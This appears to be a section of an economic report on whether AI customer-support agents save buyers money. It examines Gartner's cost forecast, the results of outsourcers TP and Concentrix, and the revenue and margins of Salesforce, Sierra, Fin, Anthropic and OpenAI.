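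### When software for workers pays for itself

Software that assists workers needs to save much less time to be worth its price. Fin Copilot costs $420 a year per worker, about 2% of what a buyer pays a Philippine outsourcer for one worker and 1% of median American pay. The Agentforce add-on costs at least $1,500 a year, roughly 7.5% of the outsourcer's price and 4% of median American pay.

If an assistant raised output by 15%, as in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, either product would easily pay for itself, as long as the buyer used the time saved. The 1.1% reduction in chat length at Alibaba would barely cover the price of Copilot for an American worker and wouldn't cover it for a Filipino one. Neither study tested these products.

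### Salesforce's saving per resolution

Salesforce's reported saving of $100 million a year looks too large to have come only from enquiries that Agentforce resolved, and probably includes other cuts to the support budget. The software resolved about 3 million enquiries in roughly a year and a half. Over that time the saving would come to about $150 million, or $50 per resolution, which is many times the cost of a routine contact. Some of the enquiries may have been technical problems that would have taken an engineer an hour. But some customers would not have contacted a worker even without the software, so the saving on each contact that it did keep from the support team would have to be more than $50.

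### Gartner's forecast of $3 per resolution

Gartner (2026) predicted in January that the cost per resolution for generative AI in customer service would exceed $3 by 2030, more than many offshore workers cost. It gave three reasons: data centres are becoming more expensive, AI vendors will stop subsidising their prices to attract users, and companies will use AI for more complex contacts, which require more computing and expensive specialists.

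Gartner analyst Patrick Quinlan told Fisher (2026), in *AI's Broken Promise*, that sellers usually talk about the price per unit, which is often very low, but many companies use more than they expect and forget the other costs of running the software. Fisher adds that, by some estimates, model developers subsidise their prices by up to 90%. The newest models can also use three to ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) for a similar conversation, and developers usually charge by the token.

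In the worked example, if the developer's 10 cents covers only a tenth of its costs, it has to charge $1 to break even. Ending that 90% subsidy would raise the buyer's price to $1.90, still well below $3, if the seller's other 90 cents stayed the same. If the model also used three times as many tokens, the developer would need $3 and the buyer would pay $3.90.

Falling model prices are the main reason to doubt that this will happen. Fisher acknowledges that the price per token has dropped for older models. Companies can also use cheaper models for routine contacts, as T-Tech did.

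Cheaper models won't lower buyers' bills by much, though, because the model developer receives so little of the price. Halving the developer's 10 cents would save the buyer 5 cents. An outside developer's share may be even smaller for some sellers. Fin, for example, runs on models that it trained for customer service, according to Salesforce (2026), which completed its purchase of Fin in September.

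Competition between sellers could matter more, and the prices above are evidence against a steady rise. Fin's list price hasn't changed in three years, Salesforce has added a cheaper plan, and HubSpot has cut its price by two-thirds. But a seller can charge less than its costs for a while to win customers, and Gartner expects that kind of subsidy to end.

Quinlan includes the buyer's own costs, such as specialist staff, in Gartner's $3, so that figure is also not directly comparable with a list price. In the first row of the worked example, the buyer pays $1 per resolution, but set-up, supervision and repeat contacts bring the total to $2.30. A company with only 20,000 resolutions a year that hires one specialist for $100,000 spends $5 per resolution before it pays for any AI. So some small buyers have probably passed $3 already, while a large company with simple contacts may never reach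 it.

Even if Gartner is right about the average cost of an AI resolution, AI could still be cheaper than people. That average will rise if companies give AI harder contacts, but those also take workers longer. In Manila, a $3 AI resolution costs more than a six-minute contact handled by a worker but less than a 14-minute one, which costs about $3.91. Buyers can also keep using workers for any contacts that workers handle more cheaply.

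Clark points out in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* that figures below $3 for offshore workers often leave out the cost of managers, training, quality checks and turnover. Matt Nalley, who works for the outsourcer Magellan Solutions, told Clark that AI will almost always handle simple, repeatable contacts more cheaply than a person. His view carries more weight than a software seller's would, because an outsourcer has some reason to say the opposite.

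Alasdair Miller is a less neutral source because he runs development at Sabio, a company that installs AI in contact centres. In *Gartner’s AI Cost Prediction Is Wrong*, he blames the way sellers charge, arguing that a seller paid by usage has no reason to limit it. He says Sabio has a contract that instead pays it for completed interactions, and pays more if customers don't contact support again. Such a contract does give a seller a reason to use fewer tokens. But if models become more expensive, the seller still has to pay for them, and it will eventually raise its price or stop offering the service.

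Gartner also predicts that rules guaranteeing access to a person will increase the number of contacts workers handle by 30% by 2028. If workers already handle another 500,000 contacts for the buyer in the worked example, a 30% rise would move 150,000 contacts from AI to workers. At $5 a contact instead of $1, this would cost the buyer an extra $600,000 a year, nearly half of its net saving. The effect depends on which countries pass such rules and how many customers then ask for a person.

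A cost above $3 is quite plausible for complex contacts and small buyers, but looks unlikely for large volumes of routine contacts, the ones AI is most likely to take from workers.

### Are outsourcers' clients spending less?

If AI were already saving buyers a lot of money, outsourcers should be losing revenue. TP, the French outsourcer formerly called Teleperformance, is losing some revenue, but apparently not from customer support.

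In TP's *2026 first half results* (2026), revenue was €4.88 billion, 1.7% less than a year earlier on a like-for-like basis, which excludes the effects of exchange rates and acquisitions. The drop came from content moderation, which TP calls "Trust & Safety". Without content moderation, revenue would have grown by 1.7%. Customer care, the largest line of business in both of TP's main regions, grew by a low single-digit percentage in each.

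TP says automation reduced the volume of content moderation, and also mentions stronger competition. If moderation made up a tenth of TP's revenue, moderation sales must have fallen by about a third. So automation can cause a large drop in an outsourcer's revenue within a year, but TP's accounts don't show such a drop in customer care.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of the amount of work, however. TP says clients are moving more work offshore, where they pay less for the same contacts, so care revenue can stagnate while the number of contacts grows. Higher wages, by contrast, can raise prices and hide a fall in the amount of work. TP may also have won clients from other outsourcers, in which case its growth is weak evidence of what buyers spend overall.

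TP had expected like-for-like growth of 0–2% in 2026, but in November it forecast a decline, according to ABC Bourse's *Après un été délicat, TP anticipe désormais un recul de ses ventes* (2026). TP's *Q3 2026 Revenue* (2026) attributes the change to conditions across its industry. TP's shares fell by about 15%, and BFM Bourse's *Victime expiatoire de l'IA, l'ex-Teleperformance TP livre une croissance décevante* presents the company as a victim of AI. But third-quarter revenue grew by about 2% excluding content moderation, as ABC Bourse's *TP (Ex Teleperformance)* (2026) reports. The share price reflects investors' fears about what clients will do more than what clients have done so far.

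Concentrix, an American rival, has also kept growing, though more slowly in the spring. The table uses its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some costs.

| Quarter ending | Revenue growth | Adjusted operating margin | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 4.0% | 12.3% | 13.9% |
| February 2026 | 5.4% | 11.8% | 13.6% |
| May 2026 | 1.9% | 11.9% | 12.6% |

The first row comes from Concentrix (2025), and the others come from the results Concentrix published in March (Concentrix, 2026) and June. The growth rates aren't adjusted for exchange rates, so underlying growth may have been different. Concentrix lowered its outlook at the end of September, according to BFM Bourse's *TP sous pression*.

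These changes are much smaller than some in the industry expect. Revelio Labs reports that the chief executive of TaskUs, another outsourcer, has said AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25–50%. If clients had already saved that much on most of their outsourced work, TP's customer-care revenue would almost certainly have fallen. They may have saved that much on a small part of the work, or in their own call centres, which don't appear in an outsourcer's accounts.

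### Who keeps the outsourcers' savings?

Whether an outsourcer keeps the money it saves with AI depends first on its contracts. If the client pays by the hour, the client gets the saving because it pays for fewer hours. If the client pays a fixed amount per contact, the outsourcer keeps the saving until the contract is up for renewal, when a rival with the same software can offer a lower price.

TP is trying to sell more work priced by results, such as collecting debts or persuading customers not to cancel. This work and back-office services together make up just over 15% of its revenue. TP is also expanding a programme of AI and other efficiency measures that it expects to save €150–170 million a year, half of it in 2026.

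The savings equal about 1.6% of TP's annual revenue, so even if TP passed them all on, its clients' bills would hardly change. TP also expects to spend €120–140 million on restructuring this year to achieve these savings.

TP's profits haven't risen so far. Its operating margin before restructuring costs was 13.6% in the first half of 2026, the same as a year earlier, which TP attributes partly to tight control of overheads and its own use of AI. Including the €109 million it had already spent on restructuring would reduce that margin to about 11.3%. In its core business, which includes customer care, the margin fell from 11.0% to 10.5%. Most of TP's savings should start to appear in the second half of the year. It aims for a group margin of about 15.5% in 2028, so it clearly hopes to keep some of those savings.

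Falling margins at Concentrix and in TP's core business are consistent with competition forcing outsourcers to pass their savings on to clients, but there are other explanations. TP attributes the fall in its core margin mostly to exchange rates and rising wages in Latin America. To show that clients are getting the savings, we'd need to compare prices for similar contacts before and after the outsourcer introduced AI, and neither company's published results include those prices.

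TP also earns money from the growth of AI by selling data services for AI, in which people do work that goes into developing models. Its sales of these services grew by a double-digit percentage in the first half of 2026. Some of the money that companies spend on AI therefore pays workers at an outsourcer.

### How competition can pass the saving to customers

A buyer may not keep its saving for long if its rivals can buy the same software. Suppose an online shop receives 4 million orders a year and saves $1.35 million, as in the first row of the worked example, or about 34 cents per order. At first the shop can keep this as profit. When a competitor achieves the same saving and cuts its prices by 34 cents per order, the shop has to follow or lose sales. If it follows, both shops earn roughly what they did before, and their customers get the saving.

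Companies may use the saving to improve service instead of lowering prices. A shop could offer free returns, answer questions at night or put more people on difficult complaints. Customers would probably not notice a small price cut. At Klarna, support costs about 17 cents per transaction, so even halving it would save less than 9 cents.

How much of its savings a company passes on to customers depends on how easily they can leave. Shoppers can compare prices in seconds, but people seldom change banks, so a bank can keep more of what it saves. A shop also has a reason to cut its prices and sell more if AI makes each additional order cheaper to support. It has much less reason to if the saving is the same however much it sells.

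If only one company has good AI support, it can keep the whole saving because its rivals can't match its costs. That advantage is unlikely to last when anyone can buy the software for 99 cents per outcome. Companies that delay may then have to buy it just to keep up, and their profits may be no higher than before they cut their support staff.

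## Revenue and margins of companies that sell AI support agents

If support layoffs make AI companies richer, the sellers of AI support agents should be among the first to benefit. Salesforce and Sierra, two of the largest, have large and fast-growing AI sales, but neither reports those sales alongside the cost of delivering them.

| Seller | Latest figure | What it measures | Growth in a year | Gross margin |
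|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, all products | $11.63 billion, August–October 2026 | Recognised revenue | 13% | 76.7% in the previous quarter |
| Salesforce's Agentforce | Over $1.5 billion, July 2026 | Run rate | Over 240% | Not disclosed |
| Sierra | Over $400 million, November 2026 | Run rate | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Fin (formerly Intercom) and Contentful together | $200 million up to January 2027 | Revenue forecast by Salesforce, their new owner | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
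| Zendesk, Decagon | Private companies without public quarterly accounts | | | |

### Revenue, run rates and signed contracts

Recognised revenue is what a company has earned by delivering its service over a period. Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is a run rate that scales up a company's recurring sales at one date to a full year. When a company is growing fast, its ARR can be much higher than its recognised revenue. If a seller's monthly revenue rises steadily from $10 million in January to $33 million in December, it earns $258 million that year but ends the year with a run rate of $396 million.

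Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) gives ARR of over $400 million. *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this as "revenue passes $400M", but Sierra's revenue over the previous twelve months was probably well below that. Its run rate may also be less secure than a subscription business's, because Sierra charges for outcomes. If its software resolves fewer contacts, Sierra may earn less, depending on the minimum payments in its contracts.

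Signed contracts are a third measure. At the end of July 2026, customers had committed to pay Salesforce $66.3 billion for services it had yet to deliver, $33.5 billion of it within a year, according to Salesforce (2026). These contracts cover all Salesforce products, so the total is weak evidence of demand for AI support.

### Agentforce's sales

Quartz reports that Agentforce's run rate had passed $500 million by late 2025. It exceeded $1.5 billion in July 2026, but Salesforce widened the definition that quarter to include other AI products, such as Slackbot, the assistant in its workplace chat program. If Salesforce compared the wider measure with a narrower one from 2025, some of the 240% growth comes from the new definition. Agentforce also does work outside customer support, so the support share of the $1.5 billion is unknown.

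The next quarter's results had no separate figure for Agentforce, according to *Salesforce Just Stopped Reporting Agentforce Revenue* (Jadeja, 2026). Salesforce now includes its AI sales in a segment called Data 360, Platform, and Other, whose revenue rose 26% to $3.695 billion. That growth may come more from an acquisition than from AI. Informatica, which Salesforce bought in late 2025, contributed $470 million to the quarter's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). If all of that falls in this segment, the rest of the segment grew by only about 10%.

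Salesforce still publishes a count of the tasks its AI completes, but it has changed that measure too. It reported 7.2 billion tasks for August to October, compared with a restated 4 billion for an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). In August it had reported 3.2 billion for May to July. If the 4 billion refers to the same three months, the new definition raised the count by a quarter.

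Agentforce has an annual run rate of $1.5 billion, or about $375 million a quarter. That is large for an AI support business but only 3.3% of Salesforce's revenue.

### Sierra, Fin, Decagon and Zendesk

Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, founded Sierra with Clay Bavor. Its customers include JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo and HSBC. In November 2026 it was raising $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, about 75 times its annualized revenue.

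We can roughly estimate how much human work Sierra's sales represent. The company charges $1 to $2.50 per resolution, according to AgentScout's *Sierra's $15.8B Journey* (2026), a secondary source. If all $400 million of its sales came from support at those prices, its software would resolve 160–400 million contacts a year. That would take 13,000–33,000 people, assuming six minutes per contact and 1,200 productive hours per worker a year, as in the earlier examples. The true number is probably lower, because Sierra also charges for outcomes such as new loans, and some customers would never have contacted a person.

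Suppose AI had caused all of the recent decline in call-centre employment, roughly 800,000 jobs worldwide. By the same arithmetic, at 12,000 six-minute contacts per worker a year and $1 per resolution, AI sellers would have $9.6 billion in annual revenue from replacing those workers. Agentforce and Sierra together have an annual revenue run rate of about $1.9 billion, some of it from other kinds of work. Other sellers and companies that build their own software could account for much of the difference, but so could offshoring and weak demand.

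Salesforce agreed to buy Fin for $3.6 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Salesforce to buy Irish-founded tech firm Fin for $3.6bn* (2026). Salesforce expected Fin and Contentful, another company it was buying, to add $200 million to its revenue by the end of January 2027. Both deals were due to close a few weeks after that forecast, so the $200 million covers only part of a year, and the two companies together probably bring in $500–600 million annually. On that estimate, the price is at least six times Fin's annual revenue.

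That is a much lower multiple than Sierra's 75, even if Fin accounts for only a small part of the combined revenue. Investors in Sierra are presumably paying for expected growth, while Fin came with an older business selling software for support workers. Salesforce has also agreed to buy Cresta, another customer-service automation company, for $2.7 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). Future growth in Salesforce's AI sales will therefore include revenue from companies it bought.

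Decagon's finances are even less clear. In *AI Agent 新創 Decagon 傳洽談出售，ServiceNow 考慮出手*, 何 (2026) cites a Business Insider report that the company was looking for a buyer and had held early talks with ServiceNow. ServiceNow denied being interested, according to PYMNTS's *ServiceNow Denies Reports of Takeover Interest in AI Agent Startup Decagon* (2026). Decagon had raised over $400 million in total, and investors had valued it at $4.5 billion earlier in the year. A valuation reflects what investors hope a company will earn, so we can infer almost nothing about Decagon's current profits from it.

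Zendesk stopped publishing quarterly results after investors took it private in 2022. It sold software to support teams long before it sold AI, so its accounts would be a good place to look for the effect of customers cutting those teams.

### When customers cut the workers who use the software

Established sellers such as Salesforce and Zendesk have traditionally charged per seat, meaning for each support worker who uses their software. A customer that cuts its support team needs fewer seats, so the seller's AI revenue has to replace the lost seat revenue before total sales can grow.

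Take the company from the earlier staffing example, which goes from 139 support workers to 97 when AI resolves half of its million contacts a year. Suppose it pays $1,800 a year per seat and $1 per resolution, and the seller's gross margin is 80% on seats and 50% on AI. (These prices and margins are invented.)

| What the customer does | Seat revenue | AI revenue | Total revenue | Seller's gross profit |
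|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses no AI | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| Buys AI from the same seller | $175,000 | $500,000 | $675,000 | $390,000 |
| Buys AI from a rival | $175,000 | $0 | $175,000 | $140,000 |

The seller loses $75,000 of seat revenue and must charge 15 cents per resolution to replace it. Replacing the lost gross profit takes 24 cents, because AI costs more to deliver than seats. Both prices are far below current list prices. The greater danger to the seller is that the customer keeps its software for the remaining workers but buys AI from a company like Sierra, as in the last row. If all its customers cut staff this way, the seller has to win the AI contracts of about a quarter of them to maintain its gross profit.

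Taylor argues that established sellers will struggle with this. TBPN Digest's *Bret Taylor on Sierra's $350M raise, beating incumbent SaaS* (2025) summarises his view that charging by the seat gives their salespeople a reason to keep customers' headcount up. In Sequoia Capital's *How AI is Reinventing Software Business Models ft. Bret Taylor of Sierra*, he also explains why moving from subscriptions to charging for outcomes is harder for them than for start-ups. His point about incentives is plausible, but his company, Sierra, sells the competing product, and Sequoia has invested in Sierra.

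A seller can also protect its revenue by charging more per seat. In the example, raising the price by 43% would bring in as much from 97 workers as the old price did from 139. Salesforce seems to be trying a version of this with premium editions that include AI features, and it said in August that their bookings had more than doubled in a quarter.

Salesforce's results so far show little sign of lost seats. Revenue from its customer-service software rose 9% to $2.5 billion in August to October 2025, according to Zacks. Salesforce calls this line Agentforce Service, but most of the revenue must have come from older software, since the AI product's run rate was then only a little over half a billion dollars a year. In December 2026, Benioff described seats as "durable", according to Wheatley.

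These results are only weak evidence that AI won't reduce the number of seats customers buy. Customers usually commit to a number of seats for a year or more, so a company that cuts its support team may keep paying for unused seats until its contract ends. Benioff also said that Salesforce had extended the length of its contracts, which would delay the effect further. The 9% growth is from a year ago, when customers were using much less AI.

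### What a resolution costs the seller

Ordinary software costs little to run for one more user, which helps to explain why Salesforce's gross margin on subscriptions is about 81%. Generative AI is different because the computing it needs rises almost in line with the number of users, as Fisher points out. A seller that charges by outcome also pays for the attempts that fail:

gross profit per resolution = price − (cost per attempt ÷ share resolved) − engineers' cost per resolution

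Taylor has said that Sierra agrees a price per resolved case in advance and charges nothing when its software passes the customer to a person, according to AgentScout. Sierra's software resolves 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the field, according to *Reading Notes*, a summary of Taylor's views. If each attempt costs 15 cents, the seller spends about 17 cents per resolved case at a 90% resolution rate and 30 cents at 50%.

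The other large cost is staff. Sellers often place engineers with a new customer to connect the software to its systems and fix problems. In the next invented example, a customer sends the seller a million contacts a year. Each attempt costs the seller 15 cents, including 10 cents that it pays the model developer. The engineers cost $300,000 a year unless the table gives another figure.

| Case | Revenue | Cost of attempts | Engineers | Gross margin |
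|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% resolved at $1 | $900,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 | 50% |
| 50% resolved at $1 | $500,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 | 10% |
| 50% resolved at $1, attempts cost 5 cents | $500,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 | 30% |
| 50% resolved at $1, engineers cost $100,000 | $500,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| 90% resolved at 50 cents | $450,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 | 0% |

A low price can wipe out the profit even when the software works well. The cost of engineers can also affect profit more than the cost of the model, particularly with a small customer, because engineering costs don't fall in proportion to the number of contacts. They should fall over time, though, if most of the engineers' work is setting up the software. Sierra sells a tool, Ghostwriter, that it says can build, test and deploy AI support agents, so Sierra may need fewer engineers per customer in future.

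Salesforce's professional services, which include helping customers set up its products, brought in $525 million in May to July 2026 and cost $628 million to provide. The loss was twice as large as a year earlier, but these services cover all of Salesforce's software, so AI may not be the reason. Sellers can also count engineers' pay under sales or research, which raises their reported gross margin but not their profit.

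Sellers have published little about inference costs. Intercom was spending $250,000 a month on a single summarising task with one of OpenAI's GPT models, according to *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026). That equals the revenue from about 250,000 resolutions at Intercom's list price of 99 cents. If Intercom was selling 2.5 million resolutions a month, which is only a guess, the task would have cost 10 cents per resolution. Intercom then moved the task to a fairly small Qwen model that it had trained further for it. Running that model also costs money, so Intercom can't have saved the full $250,000 a month.

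TBPN Digest gives a much lower cost, in a claim that AI can cut the cost of an interaction from $20 to 2 cents. If AgentScout's prices are even roughly right, Sierra's customers must pay more than 2 cents, which may instead be the computing cost of a simple conversation. The interview summary also includes a promise that customers' costs will fall by 50% immediately, which fits better with a price of a dollar or two.

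Sierra uses several models and tells customers they don't have to worry about which one to use or how many tokens are consumed. If Sierra finds a cheaper model, the customer's bill stays the same, so Sierra keeps the difference until it has to renegotiate its price. Charging by outcome also gives sellers a reason to stop early on contacts they don't expect to resolve.

### Salesforce's own savings and its sales of AI

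Salesforce can profit from AI support by spending less on its own support team and by selling Agentforce to others. An outsider can't separate these effects in its accounts.

Salesforce's saving from its support cuts is too small to see in its operating margin. The company puts the saving at about $100 million a year, or $25 million a quarter, which is 0.2% of revenue. Its operating margin was 21.3% in August–October 2025 and 22.8% a year later, an increase worth about $174 million. The support cuts probably explain almost none of this, because Benioff had announced them by September 2025 and most of the saving should already have been in the earlier quarter. Salesforce's adjusted margin, which leaves out pay in shares and some costs of acquisitions and restructuring, rose by less, from 35.5% to 36.4%, according to 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026).

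One quarter earlier, margins had moved the other way:

| Salesforce | May–July 2025 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.24 billion | $11.35 billion |
| Gross margin | 78.1% | 76.7% |
| Gross margin before write-downs of acquired assets | 79.6% | 78.7% |
| Operating margin | 22.8% | 20.5% |

Agentforce could have caused the fall in Salesforce's gross margin. If direct costs took half of Agentforce's revenue, compared with about a fifth for Salesforce as a whole, its growth would have lowered the company's gross margin by roughly 0.6 percentage points over the year, out of an actual fall of 0.9 points before the write-downs. But Informatica's costs or more expensive data centres could also have lowered the margin, and Agentforce's own margin could be well above 50%.

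The effects of selling Agentforce and using it in-house overlap in Salesforce's accounts. The company's cost of delivering subscriptions and support rose by $376 million from the year before, which would hide a $25 million saving on support workers. When Agentforce answers Salesforce's own customers, the company pays for the computing but records no sale. Salesforce was also cutting jobs outside support, and those savings affect the same operating margin.

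Salesforce's net income is even less useful here. It rose by 87% to $3.5 billion in May to July 2026, but the company made $2.6 billion before tax from gains on its investments in other companies, and its operating income was flat.

Selling AI probably matters more to Salesforce's profits than using it for support. At an operating margin of 10%, an Agentforce run rate of $1.5 billion would produce $150 million a year in operating profit, more than the company says it saves on support. At a margin of −10%, Agentforce's losses would exceed that saving.

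## Whether support layoffs raise the margins of model developers

Support-software sellers pay part of their revenue to the companies that train the models. Two of the largest, Anthropic and OpenAI, are growing very fast, but support layoffs can explain almost none of that growth. Even if AI took over 30% of American support work, model developers' share of that revenue would probably be less than 1% of what Anthropic and OpenAI already take in. The two companies' margins depend much more on what they pay for computing and what they charge for coding and other work.

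### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, contained the first detailed accounts. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added accounts for the third quarter.

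| Anthropic in 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

Most of these figures come from *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the second-quarter computing cost. The first-quarter computing cost and operating result are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. The computing line includes the cost of developing new models as well as answering customers.

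Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and a loss in the third, although its revenue grew by 47%. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the two main reasons given in the prospectus. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity it reserves years ahead. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. The adjusted margin excludes those charges and share-based pay.

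The company's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months is almost useless for judging the business because, as Sacra explains, about $94 billion of it came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar financing.

### What the 85% margin measures

Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, cites a much higher figure, 85%, from the same prospectus. This is almost certainly the gross margin for the first half of the year. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in those six months. That is 15% of revenue, which leaves 85%.

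That 15% excludes the cost of training models. *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) points out that an earlier figure of 80% also excluded training costs. The table shows how a company can keep 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving its customers and still lose money.

| Anthropic's costs, January–June 2026 | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 15 cents |
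| Research and development | 60 cents |
| Sales, administration and everything else | 30 cents |
| Total | $1.04 |

The research figure, $9.7 billion, is probably the whole research budget, including salaries. Kahn describes it as spending on computing and infrastructure, but Anthropic's entire computing bill for the half-year was about $8.9 billion. The last line before the total is total operating costs minus the other two lines.

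Part of that remainder goes to cloud companies. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts everything the customer pays there as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost. That share therefore doesn't reduce the gross margin. If the cloud companies keep 20% of half of Anthropic's revenue, treating that money as a cost of serving customers would lower the gross margin from 85% to 75%.

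### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI is still private, and its public results come from press reports. Its revenue rose by almost 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. On that adjusted basis, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue.

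OpenAI's adjusted operating margin still improved, from −150% to −109%, because revenue grew faster than the loss. When a company loses this much, even unprofitable new business can raise its margin. If OpenAI had added $1 billion of revenue that cost $1.5 billion to earn, its loss would have grown by $0.5 billion, but its margin would have improved to about −104%. A rising margin at OpenAI is therefore poor evidence that its new business is profitable.

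There were already losses in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives reported figures for that year of $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, with payments to Microsoft making up close to half of the costs.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues aren't strictly comparable. Futurum estimates that when a customer buys a dollar's worth of tokens through a cloud partner, OpenAI counts only its share, roughly 20 cents, while Anthropic counts the whole dollar.

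### From a layoff to a developer's profit

A support layoff increases a developer's profit only if AI takes over work that the dismissed people did, someone pays extra for that AI, the payment reaches the developer, and it exceeds what the developer spends to earn it.

Support layoffs often have little to do with AI that answers customers. Uber, for instance, cut jobs partly to prepare for using more AI later. A developer's revenue depends on how much companies use its model, whether or not they cut staff. When Commonwealth Bank reversed its 45 job cuts, it kept its voice bot, so its AI bill may not have changed.

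Model developers can also earn revenue when a company cuts support workers to fund AI that doesn't replace them. If the company dismisses 50 support workers and spends their wages on AI tools for its programmers, a model developer may gain substantial revenue, all of it from coding.

A company can start using a model for support without paying the developer more. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving large customers to multi-year contracts that offer lower prices in return for a minimum spend. A company that has committed to $10 million a year but uses only $8 million can add $1 million of support work at no extra charge, and Anthropic gets new revenue only once usage passes $10 million.

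A buyer's payment for AI support may not reach the developers of Claude or GPT. T-Tech runs its support software on a Qwen model on its own computers, and Fin has trained its own models for customer service. If the buyer does use Claude or GPT, the support-software seller still keeps most of what the buyer pays, and a cloud company may take a further share.

Anthropic's list prices give an idea of what a developer charges for one contact. Anthropic charges for the tokens a model reads and, at a higher rate, for those it writes. Suppose that for one contact the model reads 20,000 tokens, including its instructions and the customer's order history, and writes 1,000.

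| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Price of the contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | 5 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 10 cents |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | 25 cents |

The prices are from Sacra and the token counts are invented. Anthropic charges a lower rate for text the model has already read, such as the instructions, so sellers can also pay less by reusing it. A seller that chooses the cheapest adequate model may therefore pay the developer only a few cents.

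At an 85% gross margin, a contact that brings in 10 cents costs the developer 1.5 cents to serve. But that is an average, and extra use can cost much more when a developer is short of computing capacity. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its computing costs by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents for each added dollar of revenue. In the previous quarter, computing costs had risen by 32 cents for each added dollar. Some of the spending went on research, so we can't treat 80 cents as the cost of serving customers, but a developer that has to rent computers at short notice probably earns well below its average margin on new work.

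The effect of support layoffs on a model developer's margins depends on which margin is measured. Even a profitable support contract can lower the gross margin, if it earns less gross profit per dollar of revenue than the developer's existing business. If support work earned Anthropic a gross margin of 70%, each contract would add to gross profit but pull down the 85% average. The operating margin would probably rise, because Anthropic wouldn't need to train another model to serve those customers.

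### What developers disclose about support revenue

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a figure for customer support. Anthropic divides its revenue by how customers pay. Sacra reports that usage charges brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions the rest. The usage charges presumably include payments from support-software sellers, along with those from companies that sell coding tools and banks that analyse documents.

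The evidence suggests that coding matters far more than customer support. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview published before the prospectus, calls Claude Code, the company's programming tool, its biggest source of growth. By February 2026, Claude Code had passed a run rate of $2.5 billion a year, about 13% of Anthropic's annualized revenue for that quarter. That figure excludes revenue from companies that pay for Claude models through other coding products.

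Michael Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, likewise attributes Anthropic's revenue growth to Claude Code and to Cowork, a similar tool for office work. He calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Greater use of AI by programmers and office workers therefore seems to have improved the company's finances much more than support layoffs did.

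OpenAI now gets most of its revenue from businesses, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). A lot of that could come from customer support, but businesses also buy coding tools and ChatGPT accounts for their staff.

We can roughly estimate how much model developers currently earn from customer support by starting with the companies that sell AI support products. Salesforce's Agentforce and Sierra together have annualized revenue of about $1.9 billion. If they paid 10% of that to model developers, the developers would receive $190 million a year. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that pace, so the payments would equal about 0.2% of their revenue. This estimate leaves out smaller sellers and companies such as Klarna that build on a developer's model directly, but doubling or tripling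 it to allow for them would still put it below 1% of their revenue.

### How large the effect could become

The United States had about 2.75 million customer service representatives at the latest count. At the median pay of $39,680, their wages total about $109 billion a year. That is almost exactly what Anthropic and OpenAI together would take in over a year at their third-quarter revenue pace.

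In the earlier worked example, the developer received 2 cents per dollar of wages avoided. If the seller used a model as expensive as Fable 5.1, at 25 cents for a contact that would otherwise cost $5 in wages, the developer would receive 5 cents per dollar. If the developer sold the AI support agent directly for $1 per resolution, it would receive 20 cents per dollar.

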